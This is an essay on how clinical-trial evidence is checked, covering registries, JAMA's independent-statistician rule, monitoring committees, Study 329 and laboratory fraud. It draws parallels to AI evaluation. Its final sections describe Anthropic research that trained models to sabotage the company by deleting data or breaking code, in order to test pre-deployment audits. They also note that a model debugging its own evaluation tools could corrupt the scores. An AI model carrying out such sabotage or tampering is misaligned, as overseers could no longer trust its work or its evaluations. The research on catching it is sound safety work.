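Even a registry that nobody enforces is useful to outsiders. Without one, the FDA couldn't have calculated that 29.6% of trials were missing results, and Oostrom couldn't have estimated how many antidepressant trials never appeared. Goldacre and colleagues would have had no record of the original outcomes for most of the trials they checked. Researchers may also behave better when they know somebody might check the registry, which would explain why Decker and Ottaviani found no jump among preregistered trials.

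A trial registry is much less useful to a doctor who reads only the article than to one who also checks the registry entry. If a sponsor switches the outcome, the entry still shows the original, but the article gives the doctor no reason to check it. Journals never published 35 of the 58 letters about switched outcomes, and the rest appeared after the articles, often months later.

The same journals had much more success in getting trials registered than in getting changed outcomes declared. They told researchers that they wouldn't consider an unregistered trial, and registration became normal. They also endorsed a rule that authors must declare changed outcomes, but they didn't reliably reject articles that broke it, and authors declared only about one in seven of the outcomes they added. The 2007 law also contributed to the rise in registration, and checking for a registration number is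 much quicker than comparing a trial's reported outcomes with its registered ones. But a threat to refuse publication seems to have worked where editors could easily carry it out.

The FDA's review of new drugs combines a plan written before the trial, a reviewer who compares the results with that plan, and the power to refuse approval. ClinicalTrials.gov supplies only the plan. Anthropic's August experiment had all three, but a copy of the model whose work was under review made the comparison and held the power to refuse.

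## JAMA's independent statistician rule and data monitoring committees

The FDA's statisticians reanalyse a company's raw data before a drug goes on sale, but journals rarely do this for the articles that doctors read. *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, tried to address this from 2005 to 2013 by requiring a statistician who didn't work for the sponsor to analyse the raw data from industry trials.

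### What the rule demanded

In *Publication of Clinical Trials in JAMA*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Catherine DeAngelis, and her deputy, Phil Fontanarosa, explained what a company had to do if only its own statisticians had analysed a trial. It had to find a statistician at a medical school, academic medical centre or government research institute. This independent statistician had to read the protocol, judge whether the planned analysis was appropriate, obtain the entire raw data set and run a separate analysis. The trial's article then had to report the independent results instead of the company's.

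This goes well beyond ordinary peer review, because the academic statistician could tell whether the company had left 20 patients out of the calculation. A reviewer who sees only the manuscript can object to a method but can't detect that omission. But the academic still depended on the company for the data, so if somebody had left a death off the original forms, even a perfect reanalysis would leave it out too.

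The statistician's employer mattered as well as their skill. *JAMA urges journals to toughen data review* (O'Reilly, 2010) quotes DeAngelis as saying that if anyone questioned an analysis, the editor could "call the dean" of the statistician's institution and ask for a review. A university can investigate and discipline its own staff, whereas a journal has no power to investigate a drug company.

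### The cases behind the rule

The editors adopted the rule after several prominent trials turned out to have unreliable data, improper statistics or incomplete reports of major findings, according to *JAMA Drops Requirement for Independent Statistical Analysis for Industry Funded Trials* (Policy & Medicine, 2013). *JAMA* had published some of this work itself, including a 2000 article on the painkiller celecoxib that DeAngelis and Fontanarosa cite as an example in *Impugning the Integrity of Medical Science*.

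Milder rules already existed. According to ICMJE's *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*, a group of leading journals agreed in 2001 to make authors disclose the sponsor's role in a study, and many of the editors planned to ask the responsible author to sign a statement accepting full responsibility for the trial. *JAMA* also began requiring an academic author to vouch for the accuracy of the analysis, but a signature doesn't show that the person signing has analysed the data.

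The editors' case grew stronger in 2008, when lawsuits made public Merck's internal documents about its painkiller rofecoxib. In trials on people with Alzheimer's disease or dementia, the company's internal intention-to-treat analysis had found significantly more deaths among patients on rofecoxib. Several months later, Merck gave the FDA an "as-treated" analysis that made the risk look smaller. All but one of the researchers who published these findings had worked as paid consultants for people suing Merck, so *JAMA* made them put the documents online for anyone to check.

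### Why other journals didn't follow

The *New England Journal of Medicine* preferred its own safeguard, a staff of four statisticians who review the methods and analysis plan of every manuscript and sometimes ask for further tests. This takes authors less time and money than hiring an academic to redo the analysis, but it is a weaker check because the statisticians review the manuscript without reanalysing the raw data. Some statisticians also attacked *JAMA*'s rule as unfair to industry.

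The rule wasn't universal even among the American Medical Association's specialist journals. Neale (2010) reported for MedPage Today that the dermatology journal stated it only as a preference, and that the ophthalmology and facial plastic surgery journals had no such policy. In 2010, DeAngelis and Fontanarosa urged all journals to adopt the rule, and the committee of leading editors planned to discuss it that April. No other major journal had adopted it by 2013.

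Competition between journals probably played a large part. Companies can choose where to send a trial, so a journal that acts alone may lose papers to its rivals. Trial registration avoided this problem because the leading journals imposed it together in 2005. Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist who has studied the integrity of trial data, compared the rule with trial registration in *JAMA Eases Stance on Trials from Industry* (Gever, 2013). He thought *JAMA* had put itself at a competitive disadvantage for little gain, and that journals needed a uniform policy.

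### Fewer industry trials in JAMA

When the rule began, there were rumours that some companies would boycott the journal. Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues (2010), in *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies*, counted the randomised trials that *JAMA* published in the three years before and after July 2005. They compared these counts with those of two rival journals that hadn't changed their requirements. They classed a trial as "industry" if it received any commercial money or free supplies.

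| Journal | Industry trials before | Industry trials after | Share of all its trials before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 107 | 63 | 60% | 47% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 155 | 196 | 60% | 71% |
| *The Lancet* | 106 | 129 | 53% | 61% |

*JAMA* published almost the same number of non-industry trials in both periods (71 and 70), so almost all of its decline was in industry trials. The three journals' combined total of industry trials rose slightly, from 368 to 388. This suggests that companies responded to *JAMA*'s rule by taking their papers to journals without one. If so, the rule may have better protected *JAMA*'s readers, but it did very little for doctors in general, because most of them could read the same trials elsewhere.

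The mix of trials that *JAMA* lost doesn't fit this account very well. The rule should mainly have affected trials that industry paid for entirely, since academics usually analyse the others. But trials funded solely by industry fell by only 10, from 49 to 39, while those with joint funding or free supplies fell by 34, from 58 to 24. Even after allowing for the growth of each group in the other two journals, *JAMA*'s shortfall was about 43% for solely industry-funded trials and 62% for the rest. Companies may have avoided the journal altogether because they thought it was hostile, or something unrelated to the rule may have contributed.

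Wager and colleagues saw only published papers, so they couldn't tell whether companies submitted fewer trials or the editors rejected more. They asked *JAMA* for acceptance rates by source of funding, but the journal told them these weren't available. Submissions of all kinds fell from 5,744 in 2005 to 5,354 in 2006, then partly recovered. Fontanarosa and DeAngelis wrote that submissions of randomised trials had risen every year since the rule began. That counts against a general boycott, but industry submissions could have fallen while others rose by more.

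The other two journals might also have decided to publish more industry trials for their own reasons. Displacement is still the most plausible explanation, because it accounts for both the fall in *JAMA* and the rise in the other two at about the same time. But nobody followed individual papers from one journal to another, and Wager and colleagues didn't examine whether the trials *JAMA* did publish became more reliable.

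### The argument over company statisticians

The International Biometric Society, whose roughly 5,000 members work on statistics in the life sciences, objected that the rule was one-sided. Molenberghs, Imrey and Drake (2005), in *Response to 'Conflicts of interest and independent data analysis in industry-funded studies'*, wrote on its behalf that conflicts of interest can arise anywhere, yet only industry had to have its analyses verified. Academics do have careers to advance and favourite theories to defend, but that is a good reason to extend the rule to them rather than drop it.

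In their letter *More on JAMA's policy on industry sponsored studies*, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman and the statistician Stephen Evans (2006) accepted that there were many examples of misconduct by industry. But they asked in which of these the company's statistician was responsible, and which ones a review by an academic would have prevented. They added that academics don't usually face the intense scrutiny that regulators give to companies. The letter disclosed that Rothman worked for a research organisation with drug companies among its clients, but the question is still fair.

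The rofecoxib case partly supports them, because somebody at Merck had already done the correct analysis. So does the case of GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which DeAngelis and Fontanarosa emphasised in 2010. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, had combined 42 trials and found that the drug raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%. A peer reviewer leaked the manuscript to the company, and according to Nissen, its own statisticians upheld the finding.

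In both cases, the statisticians seem to have got the right answer, and the problem was what the company did with it. That is a reason to want an outsider, since managers can ignore an employee's analysis but couldn't leave the academic's results out of a *JAMA* article. However, the rule would not have governed what Merck told the FDA. The rosiglitazone case may also have already had independent analysis. GlaxoSmithKline said that the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had independently verified its analyses of the trial at the centre of the dispute. DeAngelis and Fontanarosa objected largely to the company's decision to look at that trial's results early and publish them, which correct analysis would not have prevented.

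The editors' best argument was deterrence. Nissen thought a stricter standard might make companies hesitate to mislead the public. *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials*, a review of research on trial statistics, cites a similar argument, that independent analysis "creates a strong incentive for honest behaviour". A company that expects someone to redo its analysis has less reason to distort it, even if the second statistician never finds an error.

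### Why JAMA dropped the rule

Howard Bauchner, who succeeded DeAngelis in 2011, ended the requirement in June 2013. In his two years as editor, he wrote, the additional analyses "generally did not result in meaningful changes in the study results". He also argued that better reporting standards, wider access to protocols and more data sharing had made the rule less necessary. American Medical News' *JAMA changes editorial policy on trial-data analysis* (2013) quotes another of his reasons, that some people in academia and industry saw the policy as a barrier to publishing important trials.

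*JAMA* kept its other safeguards. Authors still had to register the trial, submit the protocol and analysis plan, and explain any changes made after the trial began. The editors reserved the right to request the whole data set and analyse it themselves if something worried them. The Oxford team's check of five journals later showed that these safeguards had gaps.

Bauchner's observation probably rests on few trials. *JAMA* published 39 trials funded solely by industry in the first three years of the rule, a rate of about 26 in two years. Even if none of 26 reanalyses had changed a result, the true rate of changes could be as high as 11% (1 − 0.05^(1/26)) at 95% confidence. This figure is rough because academics may have analysed some of these trials from the start, and trials in rejected papers may also have been reanalysed.

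A low rate of changes could also mean that the rule worked as a deterrent, with companies taking more care because they knew an academic would see the data. Companies with doubtful analyses could also have sent them to other journals. Or the companies' analyses may have been sound all along, in which case the rule added expense without improving them. The academics may also have missed errors or been reluctant to contradict the company that had hired them.

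To tell these explanations apart, researchers could have reanalysed a random sample of industry trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, where companies didn't expect a check. If the results changed as rarely as they did at *JAMA*, the companies' analyses were probably sound. If they changed more often, the rule was either deterring bad analyses or driving them to other journals, and records of where each trial was first submitted would help to show which. Researchers could also have given the academics data sets with deliberate errors to measure how many they caught, and compared trials from just before and just after June 2013, when the deterrent disappeared. Without such evidence, Bauchner's finding doesn't show that the check was useless. But the check was never likely to do much for medicine as a whole, because companies could avoid it by choosing another journal.

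### What "independent" came to mean

Other researchers used the term "independent analysis" more loosely than *JAMA* had defined it. In a random sample of 190 drug trials from 2013, 17 reported an independent analysis. The independent statistician led the analysis in eight of the 17, checked the sponsor's analysis in four and only assisted in three. The other two articles didn't specify the role. The statistician had an academic post in 13 trials and access to the full data in 11. Only seven of the 17 trials met both parts of *JAMA*'s definition.

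Calling a statistician "independent" is informative only if the article also explains who employed them, what data they had and whether the sponsor could overrule them. It is harder to make the statistician's pay independent of the sponsor. Under *JAMA*'s rule, a company without an academic statistician had to "purchase" a review, as Rothman and Evans put it, and an academic who hopes for more work from the same company has a reason to be agreeable. The university's authority over its staff was supposed to counteract this.

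Anthropic's August experiment wouldn't have met *JAMA*'s definition, because the company had authority over both the agents and their reviewers.

### Who watches a trial while it runs

An independent statistician analyzes the data after a trial ends, which is too late for any patients the drug has harmed. A data monitoring committee is a group of experts who review the data at intervals during the trial and advise the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop it. According to the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the committee is often the only group that sees unblinded results, which show how patients on the drug compare with the others.

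Some harms are obvious from a single case, because the illness is so rare that the drug is the likely cause. Detecting others requires comparing patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. If 30 elderly patients in a trial have heart attacks, their doctors can't tell whether the drug is responsible, because some heart attacks would have happened anyway. The committee can see whether 15 or 25 of those patients were taking the drug.

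Keeping these figures from the sponsor protects the trial as well as the patients. A company that knew them might stop the trial early if its drug was slightly ahead, to preserve the lead, or change the primary outcome if it was behind. In 2007, after Nissen's findings appeared, GlaxoSmithKline had the interim results of its rosiglitazone trial unblinded and published, although the plan hadn't provided for this. Nissen argued that this seriously undermined the credibility of the final results. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the interim analysis, defended it as additional evidence about the drug's effects on the heart. The company under suspicion was badly placed to decide when to release that evidence, even though patients taking rosiglitazone had good reason to want it.

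Anthropic's April experiment had no such barrier between the agents and their interim results.

Data monitoring committees date back to the early 1960s and became common in industry trials in the 1990s. The FDA strongly recommends one when patients are at risk of death or serious illness, but requires one only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent. DeAngelis and Fontanarosa reported that at least one of Merck's rofecoxib trials had no committee. In very short trials, the last patient may finish treatment before a committee has time to meet.

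### What stopping rules do

Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false success. If a committee checks a useless drug at five equally spaced points and stops the trial as soon as the p-value falls below 5%, that chance is about 14%, because each check is another opportunity for a low p-value to occur by luck. A stopping rule prevents this by setting a stricter threshold for each check in advance. Under one common rule, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a trial with five checks can stop at the first only if the p-value is below about 1 in 200,000. The threshold rises to about 0.8% at the third check and 4.1% at the last, which keeps the overall chance of a false success at 5%.

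A trial can also stop for futility, when the results so far make success very unlikely even if it runs to the end. Committees usually require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, because waiting for more evidence of harm could hurt more patients.

A monitoring committee's recommendation led Pfizer to abandon torcetrapib, a drug meant to prevent heart disease by raising "good" cholesterol, after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it. About 15,000 people took part in the trial. All of them took a standard cholesterol drug, and about half also took torcetrapib. In December 2006 the committee found that 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. If torcetrapib had no effect on deaths, a split at least this uneven would happen slightly less than 1% of the time. The committee recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer did so.

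### How independent the committees are

The sponsor sets up the committee, normally pays its members and decides whether to follow their recommendations. The FDA's draft guidance advises that the committee should still be independent of the sponsor. Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* describes that guidance as not yet in effect. The torcetrapib case shows that a committee set up this way can work when the evidence of harm is strong. It doesn't show what committees do in borderline cases, where a member who wanted to be invited back might give the drug the benefit of the doubt.

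Committees can also break secrecy by accident. They often receive data on a drug's benefits only if they ask for it, according to Cytel's *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments*. The sponsor can tell from such a request that the members are weighing benefits against risks, probably because they have seen a safety problem. A simple remedy is to give every committee both safety and benefit data from the start, and the FDA's draft supports giving committees access to both.

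There is little direct evidence on whether data monitoring committees resist pressure from sponsors. In their study of trial registration, Decker and Ottaviani also tested whether having a committee made a difference, and found no statistically significant effect on signs of p-hacking. This result is very weak evidence about how well committees do their own job, which is to protect patients and decide whether a trial should continue. A committee usually has no control over which analyses the company reports afterwards, so it could do that job well without reducing p-hacking.

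Decker and Ottaviani's analysis also found no significant effect from having a principal investigator who didn't work for the sponsor, which bears more directly on *JAMA*'s rule. Such an investigator isn't necessarily the person who analyses the data, and about nine in ten trials had one, which left few trials without one for comparison. Still, the finding is some reason to doubt that an academic's involvement is enough to ensure an honest analysis, unless the academic has the full data and the authority to report what it shows.

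## Checking the raw records: Study 329 and Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

A statistician who reanalyses a company's data has to trust that the data are accurate. In a drug trial, doctors write down what happens to each patient on case report forms. The company copies the forms into a database, sorts the entries into categories, calculates the results and helps to write an article. An outsider who repeats the calculations can catch a misleading analysis of true records. But if somebody invented or altered the records, the outsider will get the same wrong answer as the company. Preventing or catching that requires inspecting the work itself, having someone other than the company keep the records, or repeating the experiment.

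The first kind of problem occurred in Study 329, a trial of an antidepressant in teenagers. The trial's records were mostly sound, but the published account of them was misleading. The second kind occurred at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, an American company that tested chemicals and drugs on animals and made up some of its records.

### What Study 329 found

SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began Study 329 in 1994. The trial enrolled 275 adolescents with major depression, who took paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant), or a placebo for eight weeks. In 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and 21 co-authors reported in a leading child psychiatry journal that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents.

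The protocol had two primary outcomes. One was the fall in a patient's score on the Hamilton depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score at least halved or ended at 8 or below. The protocol also defined a 4-point difference on the scale as large enough to matter to patients.

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial according to that protocol. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo (p = 0.20). Response rates were 67%, 59% and 55% (p = 0.27). None of the secondary outcomes in the protocol showed a significant difference either.

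The only significant benefits in the 2001 article were on four measures that didn't appear in the protocol. The company's internal report on the trial had compared the groups on 28 measures. If paroxetine did nothing and the measures were independent, there would be about a 51% chance that at least one significantly favoured it (1 − 0.975²⁸). Measures of depression are closely related, which lowers that chance. But it also means that lucky results tend to occur together, so the four significant results are weaker evidence of a benefit than four independent ones would be.

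Le Noury and colleagues concluded that paroxetine was "ineffective", which is slightly too strong. Their standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.7 to 3.9 points for paroxetine's advantage over placebo, so the trial is consistent with no benefit or with a modest one just short of the 4 points the company had wanted.

Anyone who had the company's internal report and the protocol could have seen, without the raw records, that paroxetine failed on both primary outcomes, because the reanalysis of efficacy matched the figures in that report. Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials*, write that the reanalysis revealed that GSK "had manipulated the data". That goes too far for the efficacy data, which seem to have been accurate. The Study 329 article emphasised the wrong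 parts of them.

### How the count of suicidal patients rose from 5 to 11

The raw records mattered much more for side effects. The doctors described each adverse event in their own words, and company staff then replaced the description with a standard term from the company's coding dictionary. Most suicidal thoughts and acts became "emotional lability", which sounds like moodiness. Le Noury and colleagues recoded the events with MedDRA, the dictionary that drug regulators now use, which has separate terms for suicidal thoughts and attempted suicide. They coded the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken.

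| | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour** | | | |
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's internal report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| **All adverse events** | | | |
| 2001 article | 265 | 340 | 207 |
| Company's internal report | 338 | 493 | 277 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 481 | 552 | 330 |

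Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.21 for the article's comparison of paroxetine with placebo (5 against 1) and 0.02 for the reanalysis (11 against 2). The difference in the article could easily be due to chance, while the one in the reanalysis is harder to dismiss. But Le Noury and colleagues name three cases that others might code differently, and if all three were among the 11 on paroxetine, leaving them out would raise the reanalysis's p-value to about 0.10. The reanalysis's counts are also higher partly because they include events that happened while patients were coming off the drugs, which the company had assigned to a later phase of the trial.

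The way the article grouped events also hid a difference between paroxetine and placebo. It put headaches and dizziness, which are common on any pill, in the same "nervous system" category as psychiatric symptoms. That category had 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, a ratio of less than 2. Without the headaches and dizziness, it had 61 and 15, a ratio of about 4. The article also left out any kind of event that affected fewer than 5% of patients. If doctors' descriptions of agitation are split among several labels, such as anxiety and nervousness, each label can fall below 5% and be left out of the table.

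Some adverse events never reached the company's listings. Le Noury and colleagues read the case report forms of 93 patients and found 493 adverse events, but the listings contained only 443 of them. Somebody had failed to copy the other 50, about one in ten, so a statistician with the company's complete database would have missed them. This happened in all three groups, so it may have been carelessness. The 93 were mainly patients who had dropped out, along with eight others who had become suicidal, so the error rate could be different for the trial's other patients.

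### The original authors' reply

*Study 329* (Healy, 2015) reprints a reply by nine of the original authors, with a response from David Healy, one of the reanalysts. Keller and his colleagues said that the academic authors, not the company, had added the new outcomes before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. They said they did this because experts had come to doubt whether the Hamilton scale worked well for young people.

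If this is right, the authors couldn't have picked the measures based on whether they favoured paroxetine. But no dated document seems to confirm it. The company's internal report mentions an analysis plan from about two months before the unblinding, but Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of this plan and got none. They believe the company changed the secondary outcomes both before and after the unblinding. A public registry entry might have settled the matter, but the trial began six years before ClinicalTrials.gov opened.

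Even on the authors' account, the new measures were secondary and both primary outcomes had failed, so "effective" is a poor summary. According to Healy, GSK described the trial as negative when submitting it to the FDA in 2002, and the FDA agreed.

The trial's investigators also pointed out that MedDRA didn't exist when they ran it. Psychiatric News (2015) quotes their view that improving on old side-effect data with newer methods is "unsurprising and not a valid critique". This reasonably defends the original coding, but it doesn't explain why the article reported five suicidal patients on paroxetine when the company's report, using the same old dictionary, had seven.

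Their other main objection was that the reanalysts demanded strict statistical tests for benefits but ran none for harms. Healy replied that no trial is designed to detect harms adequately, because harms are never the primary outcome and investigators are focused on other things. He therefore argued that a lack of statistical significance is no reason to deny that a harm is likely to exist. He is right that a significance test could wrongly dismiss a real harm, but publishing a confidence interval would have avoided this and shown how uncertain the counts were.

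The reanalysts had interests of their own. Healy had been an expert witness against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another reanalyst, Jon Jureidini, to analyse GSK documents. The team dealt with this by following GSK's protocol and publishing their data, code and a record of every step, so that a reader who distrusts both sides can redo the work.

The journal was slow to react. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting the drug for adolescents, and allegations that it had helped publish a misleading article about the trial. The journal attached its first warning to the article in September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). By then other papers had cited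 the article 451 times. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026, ruling that the lawyer hadn't shown that a journal article is a consumer product. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reported soon afterwards that the journal was still investigating and hadn't retracted the article.

### A thousand hours at a remote desktop

The reanalysis was part of the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT) initiative. Its founders ask sponsors to publish missing trials and correct misleading articles, and encourage outsiders to do it if the sponsor won't. They wrote to GSK in June 2013. GSK didn't offer to correct the original Study 329 article, which it said reflected its authors' "honestly-held views". Le Noury and colleagues sent GSK their analysis plan that October, and they report that the company approved it five weeks later. Their reanalysis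 came out in September 2015, 27 months after the first letter.

Most of the difficulty came from the case report forms, which ran to about 77,000 pages. GSK put them on a remote desktop that showed one page at a time and didn't allow printing. At least 1,000 pages were missing from the forms that the team examined. Reading the forms of 93 patients took about 1,000 hours, or 11 hours each, and at that rate the whole trial would have taken about 3,000 hours. GSK had a duty to protect the patients' privacy, but it had already removed their identities from the forms. It was also odd that GSK, the company under suspicion, could approve or refuse a plan to check its own work.

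Few teams have done a similar reanalysis, so there is no good estimate of how often one changes a trial's conclusion, though most of the best-known ones did. Hughes and colleagues describe a Cochrane review of the flu drug Tamiflu, which found that 60% of the patient data from the main treatment trials had never been published. With the missing data included, the drug did less to prevent complications than doctors had thought.

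Publicly funded trials can have the same problem. *Restoring STAR\*D* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed part of an influential American study of what to try when a first antidepressant fails. It reports that the study's main publications departed from the planned analysis, and that earlier reanalyses had found lower remission rates than the published ones.

These cases can't show how common the problem is, because people tend to reanalyse trials that they already distrust. Le Noury and colleagues cite a comparison that didn't start from one suspicious trial and covered 142 studies of six psychiatric drugs. The companies' trial summaries listed 151 deaths and 15 suicides, and the journal articles left out 94 of the deaths and eight of the suicides. Comparing the articles with the summaries was enough to find these omissions, without patient-level data.

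Summaries of industry trials are now fairly easy to get. Hughes and colleagues found that, among trials published in three leading journals from 2015 to 2019, 78% of the industry-funded ones had posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov, compared with 41% of the others. But posted summaries use the company's categories, so a reader who saw "emotional lability" in a table couldn't find out what the doctor had originally written.

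### Fabricated results at Industrial Bio-Test

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) was once the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. Chemical and drug companies paid it to test whether their products harmed animals, and regulators relied on the results. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It*, IBT carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, between 35% and 40% of all the tests in the country's private laboratories.

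The FDA became suspicious because of mistakes and inconsistencies in IBT's safety data. *USA Population Safety at Risk*, from RQA, a professional association for people who check the quality of research, recounts that the FDA sent an expert to the laboratory, near Chicago, who found animals living in unhealthy conditions, incomplete data and completely fabricated records. Reading the paperwork helped because it gave the FDA a reason to visit, but this worked because IBT was careless. If its staff had invented consistent numbers, the reports might have looked normal, and only somebody who visited the laboratory could have seen that the data didn't match the animals.

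A federal grand jury charged four men with false statements, mail fraud and wire fraud over the tests (*United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra*). In October 1983 a jury convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud, and two of them also of making false statements to the government. Rosner and Markowitz write that the convictions included an employee of Monsanto, a chemical company that was one of IBT's clients. IBT had the same reason to please its clients that an academic statistician hired under *JAMA*'s rule had to please the company.

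The often-quoted figure of 22,000 is the total number of studies IBT did, not the number that were false. The criminal case was about tests on a pesticide, a herbicide and two drugs. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reports that other laboratories repeated those tests and found the products safe. IBT's conclusions about these four products may therefore have been right even though its evidence was fake.

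Regulators couldn't assume the same about everything else that IBT had tested. One of its studies had helped persuade officials to allow more of an antibacterial chemical in deodorant soaps, and Monsanto then made millions of extra pounds of it. From late 1979, government pathologists from the United States, Canada and Sweden audited IBT's studies. The Amicus Journal (1983) called the effort immense. Repeating a long animal study takes years, so preventing false records is much easier than replacing them.

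### Good laboratory practice

RQA reports that the FDA surveyed other laboratories and found that IBT wasn't the only one with these problems. The FDA responded with rules called good laboratory practice, which became binding in June 1979. The rules apply to animal and other laboratory safety studies, not to trials on patients, and their main purpose is to let an inspector reconstruct what happened.

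| Element | What the rules require | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Study director | One scientist has overall responsibility for the study | Nobody can blame a false report on somebody else's part of the work |
| Quality assurance unit | People who don't work on the study inspect it while it runs and compare the final report with the data | Catches errors and invented results while the animals are still there to check |
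| Retained specimens and raw data | The laboratory archives tissue samples, original notes and instrument readings | An inspector can compare a reported tumour with the tissue |
| Audit trail | Staff sign and date each entry, and a correction must leave the original readable and give a reason | Shows who changed a result, when and why |
| Inspections | The FDA can visit the laboratory, examine its records and disqualify it | Gives the laboratory a reason to follow the other rules |

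The laboratory must also keep a master list of all the studies it conducts. An inspector can use this list, somewhat like a trial registry, to find studies that never produced a report and ask what happened to them.

The quality unit is independent of the people doing the study but not of the laboratory, which employs both. Dishonest managers, like those at IBT, can put pressure on both groups. The unit is therefore better at catching a careless technician or a single dishonest scientist than at catching a dishonest company. To catch dishonest companies, the rules rely on outside inspectors and on evidence that is hard to fake, such as tissue samples.

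It is difficult to know whether the rules reduced fraud, because nobody has a reliable figure for how much there was before 1979, and undetected fraud isn't in the statistics for any period. The rules do make fabrication much more work. At IBT somebody could write down a false number, whereas under the rules they would also need matching notes, signatures and specimens, and colleagues willing to keep quiet. This probably deters lazy fraud, but it should do less against someone who is patient and good at producing consistent paperwork.

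A separate criticism is that a study can follow the rules and still be badly designed. Suppose a chemical causes tumours in 2% of rats and a laboratory gives it to 20 of them. There is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that none of the 20 will develop a tumour from it, so the study would probably miss the danger even if the laboratory recorded everything faultlessly. A regulator who prefers compliant studies to better-designed academic ones could end up relying on weaker evidence. The criticism is correct, but it is a reason to check the design as well as the records, since even a well-designed study is useless if its data are invented.

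### Nine patients in the Tavneos trial

Clinical trials have their own rules on records. The recent case of Tavneos, a drug for a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels, shows why the history of a record can matter as much as its final contents. The drug's approval was based on a single trial with 331 patients, run by the company ChemoCentryx. The primary outcome was remission, which experts judged from each patient's records without knowing which treatment the patient had received.

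According to a report that the FDA summarises, the first analysis, done after the company had locked the database against further changes, found no significant advantage on sustained remission. Company staff who could see which treatment each patient had received then chose nine patients for the experts to judge again. For five of them, all on Tavneos, the new judgement changed the result from no remission to remission. The published article disclosed none of this. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the article in June 2026 at the request of two of its academic authors, who hadn't known about the changes, according to Rheum Live (2026). The FDA's drug centre now says that nobody has validly shown the drug to be effective for its approved use, Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports.

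Even if each new judgement was medically correct, the result would still be biased, because the staff knew whose results they were reopening. A statistician who received only the final data would probably have confirmed the published result, since that data already included the new judgements. *JAMA*'s rule on independent analysis would have been enough only if the statistician had also seen the earlier version of the data. An audit trail shows the change immediately, but somebody outside the company has to read it.

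Amgen, which bought ChemoCentryx in 2022, defends the drug. It asked researchers at Duke University to judge the trial's outcomes again without knowing who had received which treatment, according to BioSpace's *Amgen shores up Tavneos’ FDA defense with Duke data analysis* (2026). This is a sensible way to deal with selective rejudging if it covers every patient, but it still relies on the original medical records being true.

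AI laboratories can protect their records better than IBT's clients could. In Anthropic's August experiment, a program outside the agents' control ran the tests and recorded the scores, so an agent could get a lucky score but couldn't fabricate one. A laboratory can also keep every trained model, which unlike a tissue sample doesn't decay, and test it again years later. But these advantages depend on the testing software being sound. When Claude Opus 4.6 helped to debug the tools that Anthropic used to evaluate it, the model was in a position to affect the records. If it had introduced an error, a statistician reanalysing the scores couldn't have detected it. Finding the error would have required inspecting the code or repeating the tests with software that the model had never touched.

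## Audits of AI developers: planted saboteurs and outside reviewers

Nobody planted errors in the trial data that *JAMA*'s academic statisticians reanalysed, so nobody knows how many they would have caught. Anthropic has tested its own safety checks with planted saboteurs. Before releasing a model, its staff audit it for signs of misalignment, and the company cites these audits as evidence that its current models are unlikely to sabotage its work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models that sabotaged Anthropic and checked whether the audit would find them.

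### Three saboteurs and two benign models

All five models in the test came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. To make a saboteur, the researchers told this model to sabotage the company, recorded its responses, and trained a copy on the records with the instruction removed. The instruction asked for subtle sabotage for two of the saboteurs and as much damage as possible for the third. All three still sometimes sabotaged openly, for example by deleting data or breaking code, mainly when the work was for Anthropic. One of the benign models was the starting model itself, and the other was trained further on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave.

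Petri, the automated auditing tool that Anthropic also used in its August experiment, produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. It ran with the same settings as in a real audit. Samuel Bowman, who reviews the results in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He is one of the paper's authors but didn't know which model was which.

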